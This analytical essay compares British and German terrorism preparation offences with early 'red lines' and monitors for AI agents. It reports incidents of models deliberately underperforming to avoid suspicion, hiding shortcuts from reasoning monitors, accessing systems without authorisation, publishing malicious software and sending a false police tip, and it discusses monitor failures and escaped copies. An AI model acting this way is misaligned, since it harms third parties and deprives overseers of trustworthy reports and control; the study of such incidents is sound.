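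| Wrongfulness | The conduct is wrong, and not merely forbidden | Limited, because many of these acts are innocent without a bad intention |
| Culpability | The person has a guilty state of mind about the harm risked | Weak alone; useful alongside other constraints |
| Remoteness | The conduct is closely enough tied to the harm | Very strong; arguably the most important |
| Least restrictive means | No milder measure would do the job | Strong, but best treated as part of proportionality |
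| Necessity | The law interferes no more than its aim requires | Useful, but hard to apply to an uncertain danger |
| Proportionality | The law is suitable, necessary and appropriate on balance | Among the most important, though courts often defer to the government |
| Rule of law | Laws are clear, stable and fairly applied | Clarity is valuable; the rest is too general |
| Human rights | The law respects rights such as free expression and association | Weak in practice, because security can justify many exceptions |

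Lee allows this order to change from case to case. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, she treats the constraints as principles, which vary in weight, rather than rules, which either apply or do not. For the offence of encouraging terrorism, for example, freedom of expression could be the strongest constraint, though the courts have mostly sided with the state. The principles can also conflict. Governments argue that it is necessary to punish people on the fringes of banned organisations, but these are the same people the remoteness constraint would protect.

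This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the framework less useful as a restraint. A minister who wants a new offence after an attack can agree with all nine constraints and still decide that necessity weighs the most this time. Lee answers that principles should normally prevail over policy here because a terrorism conviction has such severe consequences. The remoteness and proportionality constraints have more definite tests, so they should be harder to evade.

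### How section 5 and section 89a measure up

Both offences do well on the connection between conduct and harm, because both generally require the offender to intend a terrorist act. The German requirement of firm resolve is a little stricter. The criminal lawyer Andrew Cornford, whom Lee cites, criticises the British offence for covering a general intention to commit terrorism, without a specific act in mind. Someone who has not decided what to do has more left to do before he hurts anybody, and probably more chances to change his mind.

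The offences also pass the test of fair responsibility, at least for people who prepare their own attacks. If Marsh stabs the minister in April, that will be his own choice, and the one he was working towards in March. Section 5 is fair to helpers too, because it requires an intention to assist. The German rule is more doubtful because it requires only knowledge from helpers, although a man who hands a bomb to someone he knows will use it is hardly in the same position as the shop assistant.

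The two offences differ in how long before an attack they can apply. Section 5 sets no limit beyond the decision itself, so a page of notes can be enough, and it fails this part of the remoteness test. Lee points out that the law of attempt and conspiracy also applies to section 5, so in principle a person could be guilty of attempting to prepare. Section 89a passes for weapons, explosives and training, which bring an attack visibly closer. It is harder to justify for would-be travellers and for people who have only obtained materials for making a weapon. Germany has also extended liability to most attempts at preparation, so the list of acts in section 89a limits the offence less than it appears to.

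On proportionality, both offences are clearly suitable for preventing attacks. Whether they are necessary is more contentious. Germany's list of dangerous steps suggests that a country can manage without Parliament's "any conduct" wording. But a legislature that writes such a list will sometimes leave a step out, as Germany did with ordinary knives, and an attacker may find the gap before the legislature does. Parliament therefore had a respectable reason to keep its wording open. It is harder to see why it needed to make the first trivial step enough for a conviction, when the police can watch a suspect or arrest him on suspicion.

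The last part of the test is whether the burden is appropriate on balance, and section 89a does clearly better on this. Its sentences are lower, and a court can let off someone who gives up the plan. The British guideline adjusts the sentence to how far the offender had got, but even the most limited preparations start at four years. Parliament could remove much of the unfairness by adding a withdrawal provision like Germany's, without narrowing the conduct the offence covers. Marsh would then have a reason to throw the knife away in March, though a court would still decide whether to believe him.

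## Whether the objections apply when the subject is an AI agent

Suppose an accountancy firm leaves an AI agent to reconcile a client's books overnight. The agent copies a manager's password, which the task does not require, and rents a second server. A monitor detects both steps and halts the agent before it harms anyone. Critics of preparation offences would object if a junior accountant were imprisoned for the same two steps. Little has been published on whether their objections also apply to software, so most of the answers below are inferred from arguments about people.

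### An instrument without a guilty mind

Legally, the halt is not a punishment, because the agent cannot commit a crime. The Law Commission (2025) explains in a discussion paper on AI that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) write in *Operational Agency* that US law similarly treats an AI system as property, "a mere instrument", which cannot have the guilty mind that most crimes require. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have also banned AI personhood by statute. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that these bans change little for now, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose, but stop judges from recognising any later.

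Section 5 therefore applies only if a person has the necessary intention. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tricks an agent into planning a terrorist attack. The agent hires people online to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find a big sporting event and get tickets. Each errand is legal, and none of the people hired knows about the others. The user would be guilty under section 5 from his first instruction, but the people running the errands would be innocent.

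But if no human wanted an attack and the agent planned one because of a fault, nobody would have committed the offence, however far the preparations had gone. Agents sometimes take steps nobody asked for. Krook cites one built by Alibaba that started mining cryptocurrency during training.

A red line can apply to an AI agent without proof of intent because it works as a safety rule, like the other limits on technology that the World Economic Forum group compares it to. An inspector who finds that a car's brakes are failing takes the car off the road without considering anyone's intent.

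### Objections that need a person

The objection about desert does not apply because halting an agent does not involve accusing anyone. If the monitor was wrong about the accountancy agent, an engineer restarts it, and nobody gets a criminal record.

Liberty matters in Marsh's case because he would spend years in prison. The agent has no life outside its task and, on the usual view, no stake in finishing it.

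The agent may also have been about to stop. Perhaps it copied the password by mistake and would have deleted it a second later. Peter Ramsay objected that preparation offences fail to treat offenders as people who can reason about what they do, and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a program in this way. But the practical case for rewarding withdrawal still partly applies, because an agent may learn to conceal its missteps if training rewards it less for reporting them than for concealing them.

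Punishing citizens for their thoughts is alarming. OpenAI, by contrast, uses detectors to inspect its models' internal activity all the time, and the models have no right to privacy that would prevent this. However, monitoring an agent closely can also mean reading whatever the user has given it, in this case a client's accounts. Both the user and the client have a claim to privacy.

Günther Jakobs's enemy criminal law appalled German scholars because it treated a human being as a mere source of danger, but it is fair to describe a faulty machine that way.

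Of Florence Lee's nine constraints, culpability and wrongfulness do not apply to an AI agent. Remoteness still matters, but now because a step far from any harm is weak evidence that harm will follow, whether or not it would be fair to blame anyone for that step. Proportionality applies in full, because every halt burdens someone, even if it does not burden the agent.

### If some AI systems have moral status

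Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that it is safe to assume AI systems have no interests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites Long, Sebo and Sims, and Bradley and Saad, who argue that safety and welfare may conflict. For example, many safety tests involve deceiving the model about its situation, which would be ethically troubling if the model had interests. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI welfare counts confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as harms on the face of it. A developer might use all four to enforce a red line. Anthropic has called its model's moral status "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises the state bans as premature.

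If these doubts prove justified for some future system, the objections about liberty and prediction apply again. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what US law would then allow. They do not think today's language models qualify as persons. To qualify, a system might need to reason, govern itself, keep a stable identity over time, keep its promises and perhaps be conscious. They assume such a system would have a right to go on existing. Suspending it would not violate that right as long as somebody saved its weights and current state. Suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, and governments already restrict people's liberty through quarantine and compulsory admission to hospital.

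Alexander and Simon then sketch a procedure much like an early red line combined with court-like review. A trusted monitoring system without personhood would temporarily disable an AI person that showed specified indicators of risk. A board of humans and AI persons would review the case, and a representative chosen in advance would speak for the suspended system. They suggest that the government might have to justify each extension of the suspension, because an endless suspension amounts to deletion.

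They acknowledge that acting on predicted risk may be the most controversial part of this scheme, and they raise the comparison with *Minority Report*. Their precedents for it include no-fly lists and software that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. They call these controversial too, so the precedents are better evidence that American law tolerates such predictions than that it should. They compare retraining to compulsory psychiatric treatment and want courts to examine it with the greatest care.

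Others think granting any such rights would be dangerous. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, who worry that rights would rule out an off-switch. The reply that a suspension is reversible is good while the developer controls the hardware, but much weaker if a copy has escaped to someone else's server, where deleting it may be the only way to stop it.

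Belief in AI welfare could also make red lines harder to enforce. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that an agent that considers monitoring and shutdown harmful might have a motive to shield other agents from them, though nobody has established this link in current models.

For now, taking the possibility of moral status seriously would not change much. Developers could still halt agents on slight evidence, but they should save the halted agents and be slow to delete them. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly accepts interruption and correction, prefers reversible edits, and warns that a strong refusal to be deleted does not prove that a system has welfare. Saving models also seems affordable, since Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

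### The people who pay for a mistake

The accountant who set up the overnight job arrives at nine to find it unfinished, with a filing deadline at noon. She bears the loss from the halt, though nobody has accused her of anything. She will tolerate this once a year, but if it happens every week, the firm will stop using the agent or look for one with a less sensitive monitor.

Early red lines are a bigger problem for security researchers, because their legitimate work consists of the steps that these lines are meant to catch. Suppose a bank hires a tester to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Her agent scans the network, collects passwords and writes code to exploit a flaw, just as a criminal's agent would. She has the bank's permission, but a monitor that checks only the agent's actions cannot detect it.

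A red line on AI advice could also block legitimate questions from biologists. The World Economic Forum group concedes that a ban on advising on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A question about how a virus evades the immune system could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack, and an earlier red line will block the laboratory more often.

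These researchers are better off than a historian who keeps Taliban documents and risks prosecution under section 58. But they have less protection in one respect, because a biologist who is blocked may get only an error message, while the historian can put a reasonable excuse to a jury. Mukherjee and Chang describe a case in which Houston's school district dismissed teachers based on scores from a secret algorithm. A federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful opportunity to check the scores. But the constitutional right to a fair procedure restrains governments, and a company that blocks its customers generally owes them only what the contract says.

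Developers become vulnerable once an official can order an AI system halted. If a statute let a regulator suspend any system that takes "steps towards loss of control", almost anything could count as such a step, much as any conduct can be preparation under section 5. The regulator could stop one company's model and overlook the same behaviour in a rival's, so Edwards's worry about prosecutors' discretion largely applies here too. The order might also harm the developer before any court heard the case, since a model suspended for three months may be out of date when it returns. A published list of forbidden steps, like the one in section 89a, would give developers some protection, as would a quick appeal.

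### What an engineer can do that a court cannot

Edwards's practical objection was that, after an arrest, nobody can find out whether the plot would have gone ahead. This problem can be partly solved for an AI agent. If the accountancy firm's software provider saved the agent's state, an engineer can restart the agent in an imitation of the firm's network, from just before it took the password, and watch what it does next in each of 200 runs. If the agent opens the payroll files in 60 of those runs, the halt was clearly right. If it only ever uses the password to read the client's ledger, the engineer should probably fix its instructions and relax the rule.

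The test is less reliable if something reveals that the network is fake, because the model may then behave differently. The test can also miss rare failures. Even if all 200 runs pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 failures a day for a model that does a million such tasks daily.

A fault in one copy of an AI system is also evidence about the others. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. According to Mukherjee and Chang, its software had wrongly classified the collision as a sideways one and carried out its standard manoeuvre. California's motor vehicle department issued a suspension order against the company, and the software fault led to a safety recall. If a taxi driver had done the same thing, the other drivers at his firm would not have been suspended.

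Krook objects that punishing a whole model is unfair to its "innocent" instances, while punishing one instance is futile because the user can open a new chat. Both points are good reasons to treat the response as a recall rather than a punishment. A recall needs only a reason to believe that the other copies share the fault, and whether there is one depends on why the agent misbehaved. If a user tricked the accountancy agent into taking the password, the incident reveals a weakness in its safeguards but gives no reason to think that copies working for honest users will do the same. If the agent took the password unprompted, every copy is suspect. The drawback is that a mistaken recall stops every customer's work at once.

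The response can also be very small. A monitor can pause an agent for ten minutes while someone reads the log, then let it resume where it stopped. The police can also detain a suspect briefly, but they cannot give him the time back. Still, a pause that is reversible for the agent may not be reversible for its user. Halting an agent halfway through a batch of payments could leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all, so a well-designed halt would wait for a safe stopping point unless the danger was immediate.

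### How much evidence each response needs

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes deviant behaviour by AI agents from unlawful and criminal behaviour. Deviant behaviour departs from what people expect of the agents. It may break no rule, but it can reveal a weakness before anything worse happens. That is a good reason to record and investigate it, but not to treat it as an offence.

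The law already varies its standard of proof with what is at stake. English civil claims generally need proof on the balance of probabilities, and criminal convictions need it beyond reasonable doubt. American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, before committing someone to hospital against their will. The scale below extends that approach to AI agents. It is an inference from these standards and from who would be harmed by a mistake, and no regulator has adopted it.

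| Response | Cost of a mistake | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Log the step | Storage, and some loss of privacy for the user | None beyond the step being of a listed kind |
| Ask a human | A few minutes' delay | A step the task does not obviously need |
| Halt the task | Lost work, perhaps a missed deadline | Reasonable suspicion, with a prompt review |
| Withdraw the model | Every user loses access | Clear evidence that the fault lies in the model; less for a short withdrawal when the possible harm is extreme |
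| Penalise the developer | Fines, lost reputation, possibly prison | Proof of the developer's own fault, to the civil or criminal standard |

Some invented figures show why the middle rows differ. Suppose a mistaken halt costs a user £500 and a correct one prevents a £50,000 theft. If C is the cost of a mistake and H the harm prevented, halting is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds C/(C + H), which here is about 1%. Withdrawing the model from everyone might cost £5 million whether or not the alert is real, so it could never be worthwhile just to prevent that one theft. But if every copy has the fault, a thousand such thefts might follow. The harm would then be £50 million, and withdrawal would be worthwhile if the chance of that harm exceeded 10%. So a developer considering withdrawal mainly needs to find out whether the fault is general, which it can do by rerunning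 the agent.

Asking a human for approval takes little effort if the agent does it only occasionally, but someone who approves 300 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

This calculation is not enough to decide when to penalise a developer, because the penalty falls on people, as it does in counterterrorism law, and the objection about desert applies in full. Fining a company because its agent might have gone on to steal would punish it for a prediction. A fine for running the agent without the required monitor, or for ignoring an alert, would instead punish a failure the company has already committed.

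Proving such a fault can be difficult. The Law Commission gives the example of an AI system that lies to a company's investors after learning that lies work. The company checked none of the messages, so it did not know about the lies. If it was not reckless either, nobody has committed a crime. Krook examined five scenarios with four possible defendants in each and found no liability in nine of the 20 combinations. Five of those nine involve the agent itself, which the law cannot hold liable, leaving four of 15 combinations in which a person or firm is not liable.

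Prosecutors may also charge only the person closest to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang report that after an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and found no basis for charging the company. California has addressed part of the problem in civil cases with a bill that became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that anyone sued for harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule does not help when an early step has harmed nobody, because there is no victim to bring a lawsuit.

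Krook would make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for public harm and systemic risks. That may be reasonable once harm has occurred. Applied to early steps towards harm, it could discourage monitoring, because the company with the best monitor would find the most missteps and pay the most fines. Legislators could avoid this by penalising developers that hide a misstep or fail to act on it, but not those that catch it, report it and fix the cause.

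## Whether purpose can be read from early conduct

A step is evidence of a harmful purpose only to the extent that people with that purpose take it more often than everyone else does, and most early steps fail that test. When Marsh buys a kitchen knife in March, the purchase is almost no evidence of what he intends, because nearly everyone who buys one means to cook with it. By the time he runs at the minister with it, his purpose is obvious. So the earlier the conduct that the law criminalises, the more the prosecution needs proof of purpose other than the conduct itself.

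An early red line for AI agents can avoid this problem by halting an agent whenever it takes the step, whatever its purpose. But what the developer should do next still depends on why the agent took the step. A rule that considered purpose from the start would also stop fewer harmless jobs, if someone could identify the purpose reliably.

### What courts rely on

Courts rarely have to infer purpose from one purchase. Hall lists the evidence that can help a judge or jury decide whether an act was terrorism. It includes the person's ideology, past violence, associates and browsing history, what he said in public and in private, how much he planned, and any mental illness. Some evidence, such as a personal grudge against the victim, points away from terrorism. When a suspect refuses to answer questions, the police may depend on the contents of his phone and computer, which encryption can make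 slow to recover.

The evidence against Jack Renshaw, a neo-Nazi whose case Lowe describes, was unusually full. He pleaded guilty to preparing to murder the MP Rosie Cooper, having bought a machete that he planned to use at one of her constituency events. The machete alone would have proved little, but he had boasted about the plan to other members of the far-right group National Action, telling them that killing her was necessary because her party was responsible for mass immigration. His own words therefore showed both whom he intended to kill and his political motive. He received a life sentence with a minimum term of 20 years.

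Safiyya Shaikh similarly revealed her purpose when she told undercover officers that she meant to plant a bomb under the dome of St Paul's. Without that statement, her photographs of the cathedral might have looked like a tourist's.

Purposes can also be mixed. Hall points out that an Islamic State attacker may want revenge or fame as well as a caliphate. He knows of no court decision on the point, but he thinks a substantial terrorist purpose should be enough, even if it was not the main one. Otherwise a bomber could escape the definition by saying he acted mostly for the thrill.

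Lowe advises investigators to look for a pattern of behaviour linked to an extremist cause, such as downloads from banned groups, contact with their supporters, or a collection of swastika flags and Nazi uniforms. He warns that the law on free expression may protect some of this material. Such a pattern is also much better evidence of what someone believes than of what they will do. Someone with a uniform, an SS dagger and hundreds of vile posts may be planning a murder, or may only hold extremist views and collect memorabilia. In Renshaw's case, it took a machete and a named victim to establish that he was planning a murder.

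### Boasts, threats and silence

Hall is sceptical about reading intentions from online behaviour, writing that "online rhetoric rarely reflects offline intentions." Many young people share violent images and boast about what they will do, but only a tiny fraction ever take a real step towards violence. Hall was responding to the suggestion that somebody could have identified the Southport killer in advance from his browsing history alone. He thinks no algorithm can scan everyone's communications and separate the attackers from the fantasists.

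Research on attackers seems at first to contradict him. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone* (2014). In 64% of cases, the offender had told family or friends that he intended to get involved in terrorism. In 82%, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot.

Both findings can be true, because the study starts with people who turned to terrorism and Hall starts with people who talk about violence. Suppose 64 out of 100 attackers tell someone beforehand, and 10,000 people who will never hurt anybody say much the same. Then fewer than one threat in a hundred comes from an attacker. The 64% may also be somewhat inflated, since relatives and journalists look much harder for warnings after an attack than before one.

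The study is still useful to the police because it suggests that a worried friend or relative often knows something surveillance would miss. But in about a third of cases, the researchers found no sign that the person had told anyone. Marsh tells nobody either, so a prosecutor would have only his notebook and his receipt for the knife.

### What an agent writes while it works

An AI agent in Marsh's position would be easier to investigate, because most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can read it.

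A model's own words can be strong evidence of its purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". From a human defendant, that statement would be very strong evidence that he knew what he was doing and meant to hide it.

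However, training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

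Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during training. Anyone relying on the reasoning would therefore have thought the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

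Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Similarly, a plotter who learns that the police read his messages will stop writing them. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its written reasoning still had some value as evidence. But the absence of incriminating reasoning became much weaker evidence of innocence.

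Some models may also be able to control what they write without such an accident. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

A model's account can also be wrong without any sign of intent to deceive. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. It said the models appeared to believe the targets were part of a simulation, citing repeated statements to that effect in their reasoning. In September the company withdrew this explanation and accepted that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

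The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public site where real organisations installed it. Investigators later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model tended to interpret what it saw in ways that let it carry on.

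Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incident. One kind, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed it because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. By contrast, the jury in Abbas Iqbal's case did not accept that his film was a bit of fun.

### What repeated tests can add

Running an agent through the same situation many times, as in the accountancy example, helps to distinguish an accident from a tendency. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, but nine cases are too many to dismiss as a fluke.

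Counting the nine incidents does not show why they happened, because a single mistaken belief or a single bad goal could have caused them all. To find out which, a tester has to change something that would affect the behavior under one explanation but not the other.

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment of this kind to test whether models try to do what their developers intend or whatever will earn a high score from the grader, the automated process that marks their work. They call the second tendency reward-seeking. Researchers cannot tell the two kinds of model apart by watching ordinary training, because both behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

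The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy would keep the promise more often than the second if the model followed its developer's wishes, and less often if it followed the grader.

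Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's behavior depended far more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

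This is better evidence of purpose than a court usually gets, because a court cannot make two copies of Marsh, convince one that killing the minister would not change the policy, and see whether that copy still buys the knife. The researchers also tested the method on three models whose purposes they knew, having trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. In a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which was which.

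It also has limits. The researchers used documents to instil the false beliefs because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and behave accordingly. But documents can have side effects, and the researchers suspect that theirs made both copies more honest in general by mentioning honesty so often. A model may also behave differently on kinds of task they didn't test. Finally, the results describe a model's general tendency, whereas a red line has to be applied to a particular act, such as one agent taking one password. Criminal courts are cautious about evidence of bad character for much the same reason.

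Anthropic's investigators examined a particular act more closely by restarting Mythos 5 from points within the incident and editing what it saw. When they added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the software, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route in every run only when one line stated unmistakably that the system it was contacting was live and public. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

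The investigators also reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This fits their hypothesis that the model kept going mainly because it had already started.

Mythos 5 was trying to solve the exercise it had been given, and none of this suggests that its purpose was to hurt anybody. Anthropic describes its willingness to risk harm as recklessness, which Section 5 does not cover. An AI red line that copied Section 5's requirement of purpose would therefore have missed this incident, even with perfect evidence of what was going on inside the model.

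### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it works, for patterns that correspond to particular ideas. This is the closest equivalent to reading a suspect's mind. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such a monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

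A model can be aware of a grader without acting to please it, just as a student can know there is an exam and still be interested in the subject. In Anthropic's work on another model, Claude Fable 5, researchers interfered with the model's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which is good evidence that the representation affected what it did.

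These measurements are harder to interpret than a diary. In its September assessment, Anthropic relied mainly on two tools. One produces a written explanation of a model's internal activity that sometimes contains fabrications, and the other only scores single words. Anthropic took it seriously when both tools indicated the same idea, but said only that the results "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. It places more trust in written reasoning and in a model's answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience with them. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, and Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

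For now, internal measurements can justify investigating an agent further, but they are not enough on their own to establish what it was trying to do.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police an online tip about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene and offered to help. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the web page contained no description to match. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

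Haiku's false tip could have wasted detectives' time on a real murder, but its most plausible purpose was to complete a pointless exercise. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Haiku's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. It had reached a page with a form, and filling in a form is an obvious example task. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit forms in general. If a person had sent the tip, detectives would have suspected that he wanted attention or was protecting the killer, but neither explanation makes much sense for Haiku.

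The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In the others, a model used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round a restriction on data that required payment or an access token, or got round the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the earlier security incidents.

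It is easier to see a purpose in these groups, since a model that finds a way round a restriction has usually met an obstacle to its task. But this does not show a purpose to do harm. A boy who climbs a fence to fetch his ball means to climb it, and may know that he is not allowed to, but he does not intend to burgle the house. A preparation offence requires the equivalent of an intent to burgle, and Anthropic's four categories provide evidence only of getting round restrictions.

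Without waiting to settle the models' purpose, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This response would have been equally sensible whether the models were malicious, careless or confused.

### One agent log under three legal tests

Suppose an events company asks an AI agent to organise a conference where a minister will speak. The agent can search the web, place orders and operate equipment. Over a week, its log records five steps, each with a harmless explanation.

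| Step | What the agent does | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves a list of the minister's public engagements | It is choosing a time for her speech |
| 2 | Marks the entrances on a plan of the conference centre | It is planning the queues |
| 3 | Orders a large drone | It wants to film the event |
| 4 | Opens the venue's security rota with a password nobody gave it | It is checking when deliveries can arrive |
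| 5 | Holds the drone above the minister's entrance before she arrives | It is filming her arrival |

The sinister explanation is that the drone is meant to crash into her and frighten the government into dropping a policy. The agent cannot commit a crime, so to apply the legal tests, suppose a human employee called Price took the same five steps.

Under section 5, Price is guilty at step 1 if he already intends the attack, because any preparation is enough. But the list of engagements is no evidence of that intention. The prosecution would need something like Renshaw's boasts to show that Price meant to advance a cause as well as to kill. With only the log, the prosecution would probably fail even at step 4, since people misuse passwords for many reasons.

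The German offence in section 89a does not cover the first two steps, because it does not list taking notes or scouting. It could apply at step 3. A drone should count as a dangerous tool if the buyer means to crash it into someone, and since April 2026 trying to obtain one is enough, so the police would not have to wait for the delivery. The prosecution would have to prove that Price was firmly resolved to attack, that he meant to coerce the government or had another of the listed aims, and that the attack could seriously harm the state, but not that he had a political cause.

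The Model Penal Code's substantial-step test requires more of the conduct itself, which must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. Ordering a drone does not meet that standard. Step 4 is arguable, because a security rota is useful to an attacker and the Code's examples include scouting the planned location of the crime. Step 5 looks a lot like lying in wait, another of the Code's examples, and would probably be enough when combined with the stolen password. Price would still have a decent defence if the drone carried a camera and his employer had asked for a film.

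A simple conduct rule for AI agents, such as a ban on using passwords that nobody has assigned to them, would work differently again.

| Test | Earliest point | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Step 1 | An intention to commit terrorism, almost entirely from other evidence |
| Section 89a | Step 3 | An order for the drone, firm resolve to attack, and a grave enough plan with a listed aim |
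| Substantial step | Step 4 at the earliest, more probably step 5 | A criminal purpose, and conduct that strongly corroborates it |
| Ban on unassigned passwords | Step 4 | That the agent used a password it had not been given |

Only the last row leaves out purpose, and a monitor could check it within seconds by comparing the log with a list of approved passwords. The engineer could then investigate the purpose while the agent was halted.

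Suppose she finds this line in the agent's reasoning at step 2: "The east door gives the drone a clear line to the minister." An assassin or a cameraman might write that. She restarts the agent from that point 100 times, after adding a note that a film crew is already booked. If it stops ordering drones, it probably wanted one for filming. If it still orders one in 90 runs, the filming explanation looks weak, but she has not proved that it planned a murder. It may only be continuing something it had started, as Mythos 5 may have done. She could test that by restarting it from before step 1, so that it has no earlier plan to continue.

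These experiments would reveal very little if the purpose belonged to a person rather than the agent. A manager at the events company could have planned the attack and given the agent one innocent errand at a time. The agent's reasoning would then be honest and its reruns would look harmless. Any evidence of purpose would be in the manager's own messages.

The password rule also has a gap. If the venue had published its security rota, the agent would not have needed a password, and the rule would not have stopped it before the drone was flying over the entrance.

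## False alarms, missed cases and measured results

A ban on using unassigned passwords would miss a dangerous agent that needs no password, and it would sometimes halt an agent that was only checking delivery times. The second error is a false alarm, meaning an intervention against conduct that would not have led to harm. Anyone who sets an early red line needs a rough idea of how often it will produce misses and false alarms. Britain has had its preparation offence since 2006 and Germany since 2009, but their records contain far more about what the police and courts did than about whether those actions were right.

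### British arrests and convictions

Police in Great Britain made 3,867 arrests for terrorism-related activity in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before, according to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026). Novara Media reported in *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026) that 94% of the arrests were linked to the ban on Palestine Action, a protest group the government outlawed in July 2025. Without them, the total would be around 230, much the same as the year before, so the increase has almost nothing to do with preparing attacks.

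By early February 2026, according to Home Office figures, prosecutors had charged 74 of the 255 people arrested in 2025 for reasons unconnected with Palestine Action. The police had released 49 without charge, and another 122 were on bail or still under investigation.

| 2025 | All terrorism-related cases | Section 5 as the main offence |
|---|---|---|
| Charged after arrest, excluding Palestine Action | 74 | 12 |
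| Tried in England and Wales | 67 | 7 |
| Convicted | 62 | 7 |
| Acquitted | 5 | 0 |

Most of the seven people convicted under section 5 are not among the 12 charged, because the Home Office groups trials by the date they ended and charges by the date of arrest. It also counts each defendant once, under the most serious offence. Since section 5 carries a life sentence, this rule probably leaves out few section 5 cases.

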